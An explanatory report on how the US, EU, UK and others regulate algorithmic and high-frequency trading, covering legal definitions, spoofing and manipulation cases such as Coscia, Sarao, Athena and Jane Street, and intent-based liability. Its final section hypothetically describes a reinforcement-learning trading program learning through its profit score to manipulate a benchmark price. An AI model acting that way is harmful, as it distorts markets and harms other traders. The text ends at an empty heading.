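# Regulating algorithmic and high-frequency trading: the limits of securities law and the tools regulators have tried

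## How automated trading works and what the law calls algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a type of algorithmic trading that depends on very fast connections and sends large numbers of short-lived orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, says in its 2026 guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, that professional trading without algorithms has become the exception.

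Regulators worry that trading programs can distort prices, and that a faulty program can send thousands of wrong orders before anyone notices. Their rules differ considerably between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. To understand these rules, readers need to know how an order travels and which orders the law counts as algorithmic.

### The order book

Most large exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a live list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. Suppose the book for one share holds these offers:

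| Shares buyers want | Price | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 800 |
| | $10.02 | 300 |
| | $10.01 | 200 |
| 400 | $9.99 | |
| 500 | $9.98 | |

If the highest price any buyer will pay for a share is $9.99 and the lowest price any seller will accept is $10.01, the spread is two cents, and no trade happens until a buyer raises their price or a seller lowers theirs. A trader who needs 400 shares at once buys the cheapest available: 200 at $10.01 and 200 of the 300 offered at $10.02, for $4,006 in total. This purchase raises the best selling price to $10.02. A more patient trader could offer to buy at $10.00 and wait for a seller. Exchanges commonly fill the oldest offer first among those at the same price, so arriving early is an advantage.

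Sellers can also cancel their offers. If the seller at $10.02 cancels just before the 400-share order arrives, the buyer gets the second 200 shares at $10.03 and pays $4,008. Cancelling is common and mostly harmless. If traders could not withdraw outdated prices, anyone with newer information could trade against them at their expense.

### From a trading program to the exchange

A pension fund might want to buy 50,000 of these shares, far more than the order book holds. A fund manager chooses the share and the amount, and the fund's trading desk sends a broker one large order (the parent order), often with a goal such as matching the day's average price. The broker's program splits it into child orders, say 250 of 200 shares each, and chooses when to send each one and at what price limit. The broker's systems check each child order against limits on price and size, and then a router picks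 the exchange.

At the exchange, a program called the matching engine compares the child order with the book and fills what it can. Any remainder stays in the book or lapses, depending on the order's instructions. The exchange reports the fill to the broker and publishes the trade on its data feed. The broker's program subtracts the 200 shares from the total and plans the next child order. A person may have acted only at the start of this process.

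The seller may well be a program too, quite possibly one run by a market maker. A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. In the example, a market maker who buys 200 shares at $9.99 and sells 200 at $10.01 makes $4. Many market makers are principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and have no customers. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes these firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning the ready supply of people to trade with. It also notes that they link separate markets and can significantly affect prices.

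Speed matters to a market maker mainly as protection against trading at outdated prices. Suppose good news makes the share worth $10.10 while the market maker is still offering 200 shares at $10.01. If a faster trader buys them, the market maker loses $18, more than it earned from four of those $4 round trips. Both sides therefore pay to be quick. They rent space for their servers inside or next to the exchange's data centre (co-location and proximity hosting), and they avoid routing orders through a broker's desk. A firm can join the exchange as a member, or it can use direct electronic access, under which a member lets a client send orders to the venue under the member's trading code. Orders pass through the member's own systems under direct market access, but bypass them under sponsored access.

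All this is more complicated because a share can trade in many places. In the United States, the three biggest exchange groups, which own the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe, together handled 45.1% of share volume in February 2026, according to *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026) from SIFMA, a securities industry association. Trading away from exchanges, much of it inside brokers' and trading firms' own systems, made up 50.6% of volume in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), and 50.1% in July 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). Small investors' orders are a large part of this trading. Investment Executive reported that the rating agency Moody's found that 27% of US share volume in 2025 involved payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays a broker for the chance to fill its customers' orders.

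British trading has dispersed as well. In the shares of the FTSE 350 index, central order books carried around 40% of the value traded in January 2019 and closer to 25% by April 2026, according to the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026). The rest went through auctions, "dark" venues that do not display offers in advance, and systematic internalisers, which are firms that trade directly with clients using their own money. In the EU, ESMA (2026) put on-book trading at a fairly steady 75–80% of volume between 2022 and 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because ESMA's on-book category includes more than the continuous order book, whose share also fell in the EU. Dispersal on this scale is itself a reason for automation, because no human can compare prices across a dozen venues in the time an offer lasts.

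### Who regulates whom

In the United States, the regulator depends on the product. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, bonds and options on shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and most swaps. Each agency supervises self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that write rules for their members and discipline them. These include the exchanges, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for securities brokers, and the National Futures Association. The split between the agencies is awkward for programs that trade products overseen by both. For example, a firm that buys a stock-index future and sells the underlying shares in the same millisecond answers to both agencies, even though the two transactions are economically one trade.

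MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since January 2018, governs algorithmic trading in the EU, and a regulation known as RTS 6 sets detailed rules for the firms that do it. National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany and the AMF in France, authorise and supervise those firms. ESMA drafts technical standards and tries to keep national practice consistent, largely through guidance. Its 2026 briefing is not binding, but firms can expect their national supervisor to follow it. In the UK, the FCA supervises trading firms' conduct and applies RTS 6, which Parliament kept in domestic law after Brexit.

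Lawmakers wrote securities law for purposes other than regulating algorithmic trading. The American statutes of 1933 and 1934, passed after the crash of 1929, require companies to disclose the facts investors need, forbid fraud and manipulation, and put brokers and exchanges under supervision. European law has much the same aims but pursues them differently. Disclosure rules are designed for cases where someone knows a fact and might hide it, and anti-fraud rules for cases where someone deceives. Supervision of intermediaries comes closest to addressing a malfunctioning program, because a supervisor can demand sound systems whether or not anyone meant harm. Most of the rules written specifically for algorithmic trading are supervisory.

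### The legal definitions

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to venues, process orders without setting any parameter, confirm orders, or process trades after they are executed.

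High-frequency trading is a subset with three conditions, all of which a firm must meet. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) sets them out:

- the firm uses infrastructure meant to cut delay, including at least one of co-location, proximity hosting or high-speed direct electronic access;
- its system starts, generates, routes or executes individual orders without a human;
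- it sends many messages within the day, a message being an order, a quote or a cancellation.

"Many" means an average of at least two messages a second in any single instrument on a venue, or four a second across all instruments on that venue, counting only instruments with a liquid market. Two messages a second comes to 61,200 over a trading day of eight and a half hours.

Some firms that trade only for themselves are exempt from authorisation, but they lose that exemption if they use an HFT technique. When ESMA asked national authorities, they could not name one firm that had needed authorisation solely for this reason. Firms using HFT techniques are nearly always venue members or users of direct electronic access, so they already need authorisation. The UK kept both definitions, in the FCA Handbook's entries for *algorithmic trading* and *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*.

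US securities law has no equivalent general definition of either term. The trade paper Markets Media (2015) likened regulators' attitude to HFT since the "flash crash" of May 2010 to that of Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote of obscenity that he knew it when he saw it. It thought the EU had put itself in a difficult position by attempting a definition. The US does have narrow definitions for particular purposes (FINRA uses one to decide which program designers must register), but the main duties depend on other criteria, such as being a broker with access to a market. An American broker must check an order whether a person or a program wrote it. The word "algorithmic" matters much more for a European firm, because a firm that neither trades algorithmically nor provides direct electronic access falls outside RTS 6.

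China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical thresholds. *中基协专业委员会详解A股量化交易* (2026), an interview by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) with a committee of the Chinese fund industry's association, puts the threshold for mainland shares at 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or 20,000 in one day, from a single account. Over a session of about four hours, 20,000 a day averages about 1.4 a second, so the Chinese and European thresholds are closer on average rates than they look. The committee also disputed a rumour that the SEC imposes similar speed limits. It found no such limits and said that busy American funds and arbitrageurs normally send ten thousand or more messages a second.

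### Hard cases

The EU definition looks broad, and ESMA interprets it even more broadly. On ESMA's reading, trading falls outside the definition only if a human determines every parameter of the order. Many firms have a trader approve each order before it goes out, and such a firm might argue that this is more than limited human intervention, so its trading is not algorithmic. ESMA rejects this argument. If a program proposes buying 200 shares at $10.01 and the trader clicks "send", the trading is still algorithmic because the program determined the price and the quantity.

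ESMA's reading gives the phrase "limited or no human intervention" little effect, and a court might one day give it more. But the reading has some support in the EU's implementing rules, which require only that an automated system make decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. There is also a decent practical case for it, because a trader who approves hundreds of pre-filled tickets a day is a weak check on a wrong price. The question will probably come up more often as firms adopt newer AI tools. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects these systems to work in the near term mainly as supervised co-pilots for human decision-makers. A Bank of England and FCA survey described by Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, found little use of AI for autonomous trading. On ESMA's view,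 using a co-pilot to fill in the order ticket already counts as algorithmic trading.

By contrast, trading is not algorithmic when a program only suggests a trade, for example by flagging a share as cheap, and a trader then decides on the price, size and timing and enters the order by hand. The exemption ends if the trader instead gives the trade to a broker's slicing program, because an algorithm is then setting parameters of the order. The briefing does not resolve the case of a trader who reads "buy 200 at $10.01" on one screen and retypes it into another. Formally, the trader has determined everything, but the program determined as much of the order as in the approval case.

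Whether an order router counts as algorithmic trading depends on what it decides. A simple router, which takes a finished order and sends it to a venue, is outside the definition, while a smart order router that also sets some other feature of the order is inside. The status of a router that chooses only the venue, but uses a sophisticated method to do so, is unclear. ESMA's general rule excludes it, but ESMA also lists activities that count when automated, including choosing a venue by cost, latency or execution quality "beyond simple routing", and moving the unfilled remainder of an order between venues as prices change. A cautious firm would treat any router that reacts to live market data as algorithmic.

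A program that cuts a parent order into child orders is algorithmic trading, because it sets the quantity of each child order and usually its timing. The pension fund's purchase therefore counts, although a person chose the share, the total and the day. The definition covers a slow investor's execution as well as a high-speed market maker, and it triggers many of the same duties for both. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation for the 2021 review asked for rules graded by how sophisticated an algorithm is and how much damage it could do, but ESMA proposed no substantial revision. RTS 6 partly addresses the problem by letting firms scale some of their arrangements to the nature, size and complexity of their business.

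ESMA also considers that the MiFID II duties apply only to algorithmic trading on venues, so they don't cover a systematic internaliser streaming computer-generated quotes straight to clients. In 2021 it saw merit in extending some duties to these firms, including controlled deployment and a kill function, because it feared that bad quotes could set off chain reactions. Most of the banks and brokers that responded disagreed, arguing that a faulty off-venue quote endangers only the firm that made it. That argument is more persuasive where off-venue trading is small. In the UK, where the same definition applies, order books have lost trading, partly to internalisers, and other traders may well use internalisers' prices as a guide.

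### Why ESMA had to define "algorithm" and "strategy"

A firm covered by the rules must test, document and monitor each of its algorithms and strategies. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 explains how to distinguish one strategy from another, which ESMA tried to clarify in guidance in February 2026. The guidance defines an algorithm as a computerised set of rules that autonomously determines one or more parameters of an order. It defines a strategy as decision logic, carried out through one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined objective such as market making or arbitrage. A strategy must produce trading behaviour that an outsider can observe, and a supervisor must be able to test it and distinguish it from other strategies.

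Without an agreed definition of "algorithm", firms may under-report the algorithms they run, especially those embedded in a supplier's software. It is also unclear what counts as one "strategy". A firm that makes markets in 500 different shares on four venues could report one strategy or 2,000.

If a firm reports all its market making as one algorithm, a single test file covers both liquid and illiquid shares, and a major change for one thinly traded share looks like a minor edit to a large system. When prices in that share move erratically, the supervisor learns little more than that "market making" was responsible. If the firm reports 2,000 algorithms instead, each entry looks trivial, and the records of a fault in their shared code are spread across 2,000 files. Either way, the supervisor cannot compare the firm with a rival that counted differently. ESMA calls these errors over-aggregating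 and over-fragmenting, and notes that tracing bad behaviour to its source is hardest when a firm runs several algorithms at once.

The new definition narrows the range of possible counts but does not produce a single number. It suggests grouping by shared logic and purpose, which would bring the imaginary firm's count closer to one than to 2,000. But ESMA also accepts that an objective may be specific to an instrument or a venue, which a firm could use to justify a longer list. A good inventory probably helps more than the definition. The better inventories the FCA found among ten UK principal trading firms described what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and on which markets it ran.

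When several firms are involved in a trade, the rules also have to establish which of them is engaged in algorithmic trading. A firm that rents its algorithm from a software company remains fully responsible for it under RTS 6. Where one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading, and both firms have the same duties if both qualify. A provider of direct electronic access must ensure that its clients comply with the rules, and is solely responsible for this when the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II.

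### How much trading is automated

How much trading counts as high-frequency trading (HFT) depends heavily on the definition. An early ESMA study of European shares, summarised in WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, used two. Firms whose main business was HFT accounted for 24% of the value traded and 58% of orders. When the study counted any firm that behaved like a high-frequency trader in a given share, which brought in the investment banks, the figures rose to 43% and 76%.

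The fullest official EU data are old, covering 2018 and 2019. The 52 venues in 24 countries that reported to ESMA said HFT made up around 60% of share trading by volume, not counting other algorithmic trading. In bonds, HFT was marginal, but other algorithmic trading rose from almost nothing to about 80% in the third quarter of 2019. The rise was so steep that some of it may reflect how venues classified their trades. About 70% of derivatives trades were still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019.

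Most of the US figures come from the industry. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, an older article, puts HFT at just over half of share volume. Estimates from 2022 quoted in The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* attribute 60–73% of US share trading, 40–50% of European share trading and more than 70% of futures trading to algorithms of all kinds. The origin of these estimates is unclear, and the European figure is hard to reconcile with ESMA's 60% for HFT alone, so they are best treated as rough orders of magnitude.

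The most recent figure is narrower because it counts only the business that investment institutions themselves choose to send through algorithms. According to the research firm Coalition Greenwich, share traders at these institutions, apparently in North America, sent nearly 40% of their business that way going into 2026 and expected that to grow. The figure leaves out orders that a fund gives to a human broker, even though the broker's program can send one such order to the exchange as 250 child orders.

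## Market manipulation and the proof of intent

Market manipulation is, roughly, trading or spreading false information to distort a price or mislead other traders. Lawyers have struggled to define it more precisely. More than eighty years after Congress first banned manipulation, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, found American courts still divided over whether trading alone can count as manipulation. Much of the difficulty is that a manipulative order looks like an honest one. Both have a price and a size, and anyone can trade against them. Most American law distinguishes them by the sender's intent, which is a hard test to apply when the sender is a program.

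### What each law requires

| Law | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates activity or moves the price | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Same Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | A manipulative or deceptive device | Scienter: intent or, in many courts, recklessness |
| US Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | A bid or offer | Intent, when placing it, to cancel it before it trades |
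| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | Misleading signals or an artificial price | None |
| EU directive on criminal sanctions for market abuse | Serious manipulation | Intent |

Fox and colleagues point out that section 9(a)(2) describes conduct common to nearly all trading. The buyer in the earlier example who took 400 shares created two trades and raised the best selling price, and only that buyer's purpose could make the purchase unlawful.

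Section 10(b) takes effect through SEC rules. The main one, Rule 10b-5, covers schemes to defraud, false statements and practices that operate as a fraud. Neither the section nor the rule defines "manipulative". In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that section 10(b) requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. Many lower courts accept recklessness, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care when the danger of misleading people is obvious. Ordinary carelessness in writing or testing a program does not meet that standard. The disagreement among appeals courts also matters because a program that sends only tradable orders makes no statement that anyone could call false.

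The statute that specifically bans spoofing covers only futures and other products that the CFTC oversees. Congress passed it in 2010, and it defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors must show that the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order, but not that the price moved. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC accepted that recklessness is not enough, though a separate CFTC anti-fraud rule covers reckless conduct. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, notes that many of the agency's civil claims depend on proving a culpable state of mind.

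No equivalent statute covers shares, so the SEC pursues spoofing as manipulation under sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b). Criminal prosecutors have also used the general fraud laws. In *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, the defendants argued before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois that wire fraud requires an express false statement, and the judge disagreed. In August 2025, three former JPMorgan traders made a related argument in *United States v. Smith*, claiming that their spoof orders misrepresented no essential element of the bargain. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

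### Europe's test of effects

A trader can breach Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation without meaning to. An order or trade breaches the article if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. The trader has a defence if they can show both that they had legitimate reasons and that they followed a market practice the national regulator has formally accepted.

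The article also explicitly covers algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. Using them to place, change or cancel orders is manipulation if it has one of those effects and does so by disrupting or delaying the venue's systems, making genuine orders harder to identify (for example by flooding the order book), or creating a misleading signal, in particular through orders that start or worsen a trend.

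Criminal law is stricter about state of mind than the civil rules are. A 2014 EU directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. The UK stayed out of that directive and has its own criminal offences, but it kept the civil test from the EU's Market Abuse Regulation after Brexit.

Intent still plays some part in the European test. An order to sell 5,000 shares sends a false signal only if the trader doesn't want to sell them, so a regulator that calls a tradable order "misleading" will usually have to address what the trader wanted. The test's practical advantage is that the regulator can do this by weighing the trading record, without having to prove a plan.

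### Spoofing in an order book

Take the order book from the previous section, in which buyers wanted 900 shares in total and sellers offered 1,300. A spoofer wants 200 shares and would rather pay $10.00 than the going $10.01. The spoofer enters a real order to buy 200 at $10.00, then offers 5,000 shares for sale with no wish to sell any of them:

| Shares buyers want | Price | Shares sellers offer |
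|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 800 + 2,000 spoof |
| | $10.02 | 300 + 2,000 spoof |
| | $10.01 | 200 + 1,000 spoof |
| 200 (the spoofer's real order) | $10.00 | |
| 400 | $9.99 | |
| 500 | $9.98 | |

The spoof raises the ratio of sellers to buyers from about 1.4 to 5.7. A market maker's program treats this as a sign that the price is about to fall and sells 200 shares at $10.00. When the purchase goes through, the spoofer's program cancels the orders for 5,000 shares. Those orders could have been filled, but the risk was small because anyone buying at $10.01 would first have taken the 200 genuine shares ahead of them in the queue.

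A spoofer who saves $2 on a trade must repeat the scheme many times to make it pay, which is why it suits a computer program. In one cycle, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, sold five copper futures at 32755 while showing large buy orders that climbed from 32740 to 32750. He then bought five back at 32750 while showing offers to sell 184. In about two-thirds of a second, he gained one tick, the smallest step by which the price can move, on five contracts. Judge Ripple (2017) recorded in *USA v. Michael Coscia* that Coscia repeated this tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order.

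### Why a cancelled order proves little

Suppose an honest market maker bids for 200 shares at $9.99 and offers 200 at $10.01. A related future moves, so its program cancels both orders and enters new ones a cent higher. If it does this 49 times before anyone trades with it, it has placed 100 orders. If one is then filled and it cancels the other, its cancellation rate is 99%, even though it wanted to trade throughout. Coscia relied on this point in his appeal, saying that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs.

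The court answered that a trader who places a lawful order is willing to have it filled, even if later events lead to its cancellation, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. It gave the fill-or-kill order as an example of a lawful order, which the exchange cancels unless it can execute the whole amount at once.

That distinction is sound, but it is harder to apply to a market maker than to a fill-or-kill order. Market makers often cancel just when a fill becomes likely. If the 200 shares ahead of its offer at $10.01 suddenly disappear, a market maker may infer that someone knows the price is rising, and withdraw the offer. An outsider would see a program that pulls its order just before it would trade. To distinguish the market maker from a spoofer, an investigator has to determine whether the firm would have welcomed the fill in any realistic situation, which requires examining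 either a long run of orders or the program itself.

### Coscia: instructions and fill rates

Coscia had commissioned two programs from a designer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as part of a large order traded, or once the small orders had filled completely. The small orders had no such safeguards. When the CFTC asked Coscia about the difference, he said, "That's just how it was programmed."

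The trading data fitted the design:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his own small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91–264% for other participants |

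The first two rows are probably the strongest evidence, because they compare Coscia's own orders with each other. A fast market or a cautious style would lower the fill rate on all his orders, so neither explains why an order for fifty contracts would be hundreds of times less likely to fill than an order for five. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of about one size and cancel them at one rate.

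In 2015, Coscia became the first trader convicted at trial under the 2010 spoofing ban. The jury also convicted him of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, Judge Ripple held that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but that the evidence as a whole easily supported the verdict.

Britain's FCA had already fined Coscia about $900,000 in July 2013 for using the same programs on a London futures exchange. It acted under an earlier civil regime that also judged trading by its misleading effects. The FCA did not need to prove intent, though it called the manipulation deliberate. The case shows how much faster a civil test of effects can be, but it offers little evidence on whether such a test would catch anyone whom an intent test would miss, because both caught Coscia.

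### Sarao: the trader and his programmer

Navinder Sarao traded American stock-index futures from his parents' house in London. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged him with spoofing and alleged that it had contributed significantly to the "flash crash" of May 2010. According to the CFTC's complaint, his program placed several large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that other traders could see them but they were unlikely to be filled. On the day of the crash, the program changed or replaced the orders more than 19,000 times before he cancelled them.

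An order always kept away from the market price is suspicious in itself. Sarao's emails to software developers added to the suspicion, because he had asked for a function to cancel an order if the market came close to it. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

Prosecutors had less success with Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built one of Sarao's tools. At his trial in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case. Thakkar had written the tool, which kept orders at the back of the queue, but this did not establish whether he knew what Sarao would use it for. Code is good evidence of what a program does, but proving what a particular person intended usually also requires messages or witness testimony.

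### Athena: real trades at the close

The SEC's October 2014 order against Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, concerned shares that the firm bought and sold on Nasdaq in the second half of 2009. Athena did not rely on cancelled orders.

Nasdaq sets its closing prices in an auction, and shortly before the close it publishes any imbalance between the auction's buy and sell orders. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena would commit to sell at the closing price and buy the shares it needed in the minutes beforehand. A trader in that position gains if the price jumps at the last moment. Suppose the firm has bought 9,000 shares at $10.00 and then buys the final 1,000 so abruptly that the price rises to $10.03. It pays slightly more for the last 1,000 but sells all 10,000 at about $10.03.

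The SEC found that a program Athena called "Gravy" did this by concentrating trades in the final two seconds of the day. In those seconds, its trades often made up more than 70% of the volume in the affected shares. Athena employees described the effect in internal emails as "owning the game". Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The case rested on section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, so the SEC had to allege scienter, and the emails and the program's design provided the evidence. But the settlement is weaker authority than *Coscia* because no court examined whether genuine purchases, made without any false statement, could violate section 10(b). Some readings of the section would not cover them.

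### Jane Street: arbitrage or manipulation?

India's action against Jane Street raises the same problem on a much larger scale, and it remains unresolved. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred Jane Street, an American principal trading firm, from the Indian market and moved to seize 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains, which Fortune (2025) put at $570 million. The accusation concerns Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank shares, and options on it. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option when it falls.

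SEBI set out its case in an interim order, circulated in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Its main example is 17 January 2024, a day on which options expired and Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options over the 27 months examined. The index opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. SEBI alleges two phases:

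1. From 9:15 to 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the bank shares and futures on them, which supported the index. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls, adding a bet against the index equivalent to 321 billion rupees.
2. From 11:49 until the close, it sold practically all those shares and futures, at a loss. The index fell and the options gained far more than the shares had lost. The firm made 7.35 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

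SEBI says the strategy would work because the options market is much larger than the market in the shares that determine option prices. Options turnover that day was 353 times the turnover in the shares. About 1.6 million traders dealt in Bank Nifty options, while only 4,675 dealt in all three of the largest bank shares. SEBI also accuses the firm of "extended marking the close" on other days, which Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation* describes as placing large orders late in an expiry day to influence the closing price.

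Jane Street denies manipulation. In a message to staff soon after the order, it described the January trades as basic index arbitrage. An arbitrageur buys the cheaper of two linked assets and sells the more expensive one. If options imply an index level of 46,900 while the shares imply 46,600, the arbitrageur buys the shares, sells the index through options and waits for the gap to close. To an outside observer, this looks much like the first phase in SEBI's account. Arbitrage also tends to bring prices into line.

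The size of Jane Street's options bet is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The two sides of a fully hedged arbitrage would match, but the options bet the firm added was 7.3 times as large as its purchases. By SEBI's figures, about 277 billion rupees of that bet, or about 86%, had no matching shares or futures. A firm may lawfully make a large unhedged bet that prices will fall, but the explanation must then account for why a firm making that bet was also the largest buyer of the shares.

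Some of SEBI's other evidence is weaker than it looks. To measure price pressure, it added up how far each Jane Street trade was above or below the last traded price. By this method, Jane Street pushed the index up 49,048 points in the first phase and everyone else pushed it down 49,194, both more than the index's opening level of 46,574. The method shows that the firm persistently paid more than the last traded price for shares, but not where the index would have gone without it. SEBI also began its search for suspicious days with the 30 most profitable ones, which favours days when the market happened to move the firm's way, although SEBI says its conclusions rest on trading patterns, not profit.

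Jane Street's lawyer argued before the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares rose or fell irrespective of the firm's trading, and that they rose when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). If that held across the disputed days, it would weaken SEBI's account of the second phase but not disprove it, since heavy selling can also slow a rise. The firm also says that earlier reviews by the exchange and SEBI found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

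SEBI and Jane Street also disagree about a warning from February 2025, when the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, told the firm to refrain from large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI says the firm disregarded the warning in May. Jane Street replies that it paused for a few weeks and that nobody told it what "large" meant, as Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026) reported from the October hearing.

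The proceedings have not yet reached the question of manipulation. Jane Street deposited the money on 14 July 2025, and SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed a week later that the trading ban would lapse once the firm complied, but that the instruction to cease any fraudulent or manipulative conduct would remain. By October 2026 the firm had still not resumed trading in India. Its current appeals are for access to full order logs, including the identities of the traders on the other side. SEBI calls this a fishing exercise and says it has already disclosed everything it relied on. The tribunal reserved its decision on the request on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

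Indian law gives SEBI a somewhat easier task than an American prosecutor would have. Its rules prohibit transactions that create a false or misleading appearance of trading, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes, and they define fraud to include acts done "whether in a deceitful manner or not". Even so, the two accounts of 17 January differ in the purpose they attribute to the trading.

### Do intent rules deter enough?

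Some legal scholars argue that rules based on intent under-deter manipulation by algorithm. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A penalty deters only if offenders think they are reasonably likely to face it.
2. American manipulation law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and a program has none.
3. Enforcers must therefore prove the state of mind of a person behind the program.
4. That is very difficult outside the most blatant cases, because lawful and unlawful orders look alike and several people may have shaped the program.
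5. So someone who manipulates through a program is less likely to face punishment than someone who does it by hand.
6. The law therefore deters algorithmic manipulation too weakly, and may even encourage people to use programs as cover.

The first three steps are fairly well supported, although the second and third are weaker because recklessness may be enough for liability. A firm that sees its program distorting prices and leaves it running may be liable under section 10(b) even if nobody planned the distortion.

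The disagreement is over the fourth and fifth steps. One view is that automation makes intent easier to prove. A trader who cancels an order by hand can claim to have changed their mind, and there may be no record to contradict them. But a program's cancellation rule is written before the order is placed. Coscia could not plausibly claim to have changed his mind 450,000 times, because the conditions for cancelling were already in the software. Developers' emails and successive versions of the code are also dated and, unlike a witness's memory, do not fade.

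Intent can be proved in cases like Coscia's, where someone wrote the plan down. A more careful manipulator could ask for a rule that cancels an order when the queue ahead of it gets short, and call it risk control, because honest market makers use such rules too. Fox and colleagues counted 229 SEC actions for manipulation over five years, compared with 237 for insider trading. The SEC does bring manipulation cases, then, but nobody knows how many manipulators it missed or whether those who used programs escaped more often.

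Records also help prove intent only if they show what a person intended. In a notice of a 2026 article by its lawyers, the law firm Ropes & Gray recommends that financial firms clearly document what users intend and regularly audit how their algorithms trade. Such records would help an honest firm defend itself, and would help an enforcer if the instructions were incriminating. They would be much less useful in a case where a program was innocently instructed to make money and developed a manipulative strategy on its own.

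## Trading programs that learn to manipulate or collude

Learned manipulation is price-distorting behaviour that a program develops when trained to make a profit, without anyone telling it to distort prices. The evidence for it comes from simulations and mathematical models, which show fairly clearly that it can happen but much less clearly that it would be profitable in a real market.

### How trial and error can produce manipulation

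Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without anyone supplying a strategy. The program takes an action, receives a score (for a trading program, usually its profit) and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well.

In a basic form known as Q-learning, the program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that the action will bring in that situation, both now and later. After every trade the program corrects one cell:

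new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it picks one at random to learn about actions it has not tried or has rejected too early. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network.

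Suppose a firm lets such a program trade a share, and also counts towards its score a contract that pays the day's average price on 100,000 of those shares. Manipulation could then emerge as follows:

1. In a random trial, the program buys 5,000 shares in a burst and pays two cents a share more than it later recovers, a loss of $100.
2. The burst raises the day's average price by one cent, so the contract gains $1,000.
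3. The program records a profit of $900 for heavy buying in that situation. If α is 0.01, the old estimate was zero and later profits are ignored, the estimate rises to $9.
4. The program buys heavily more often, and further trials refine the size and timing.

The table does not record why the contract gained, so the program would have made the same entry if it had earned $900 by forecasting the price well.

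### Moving a benchmark

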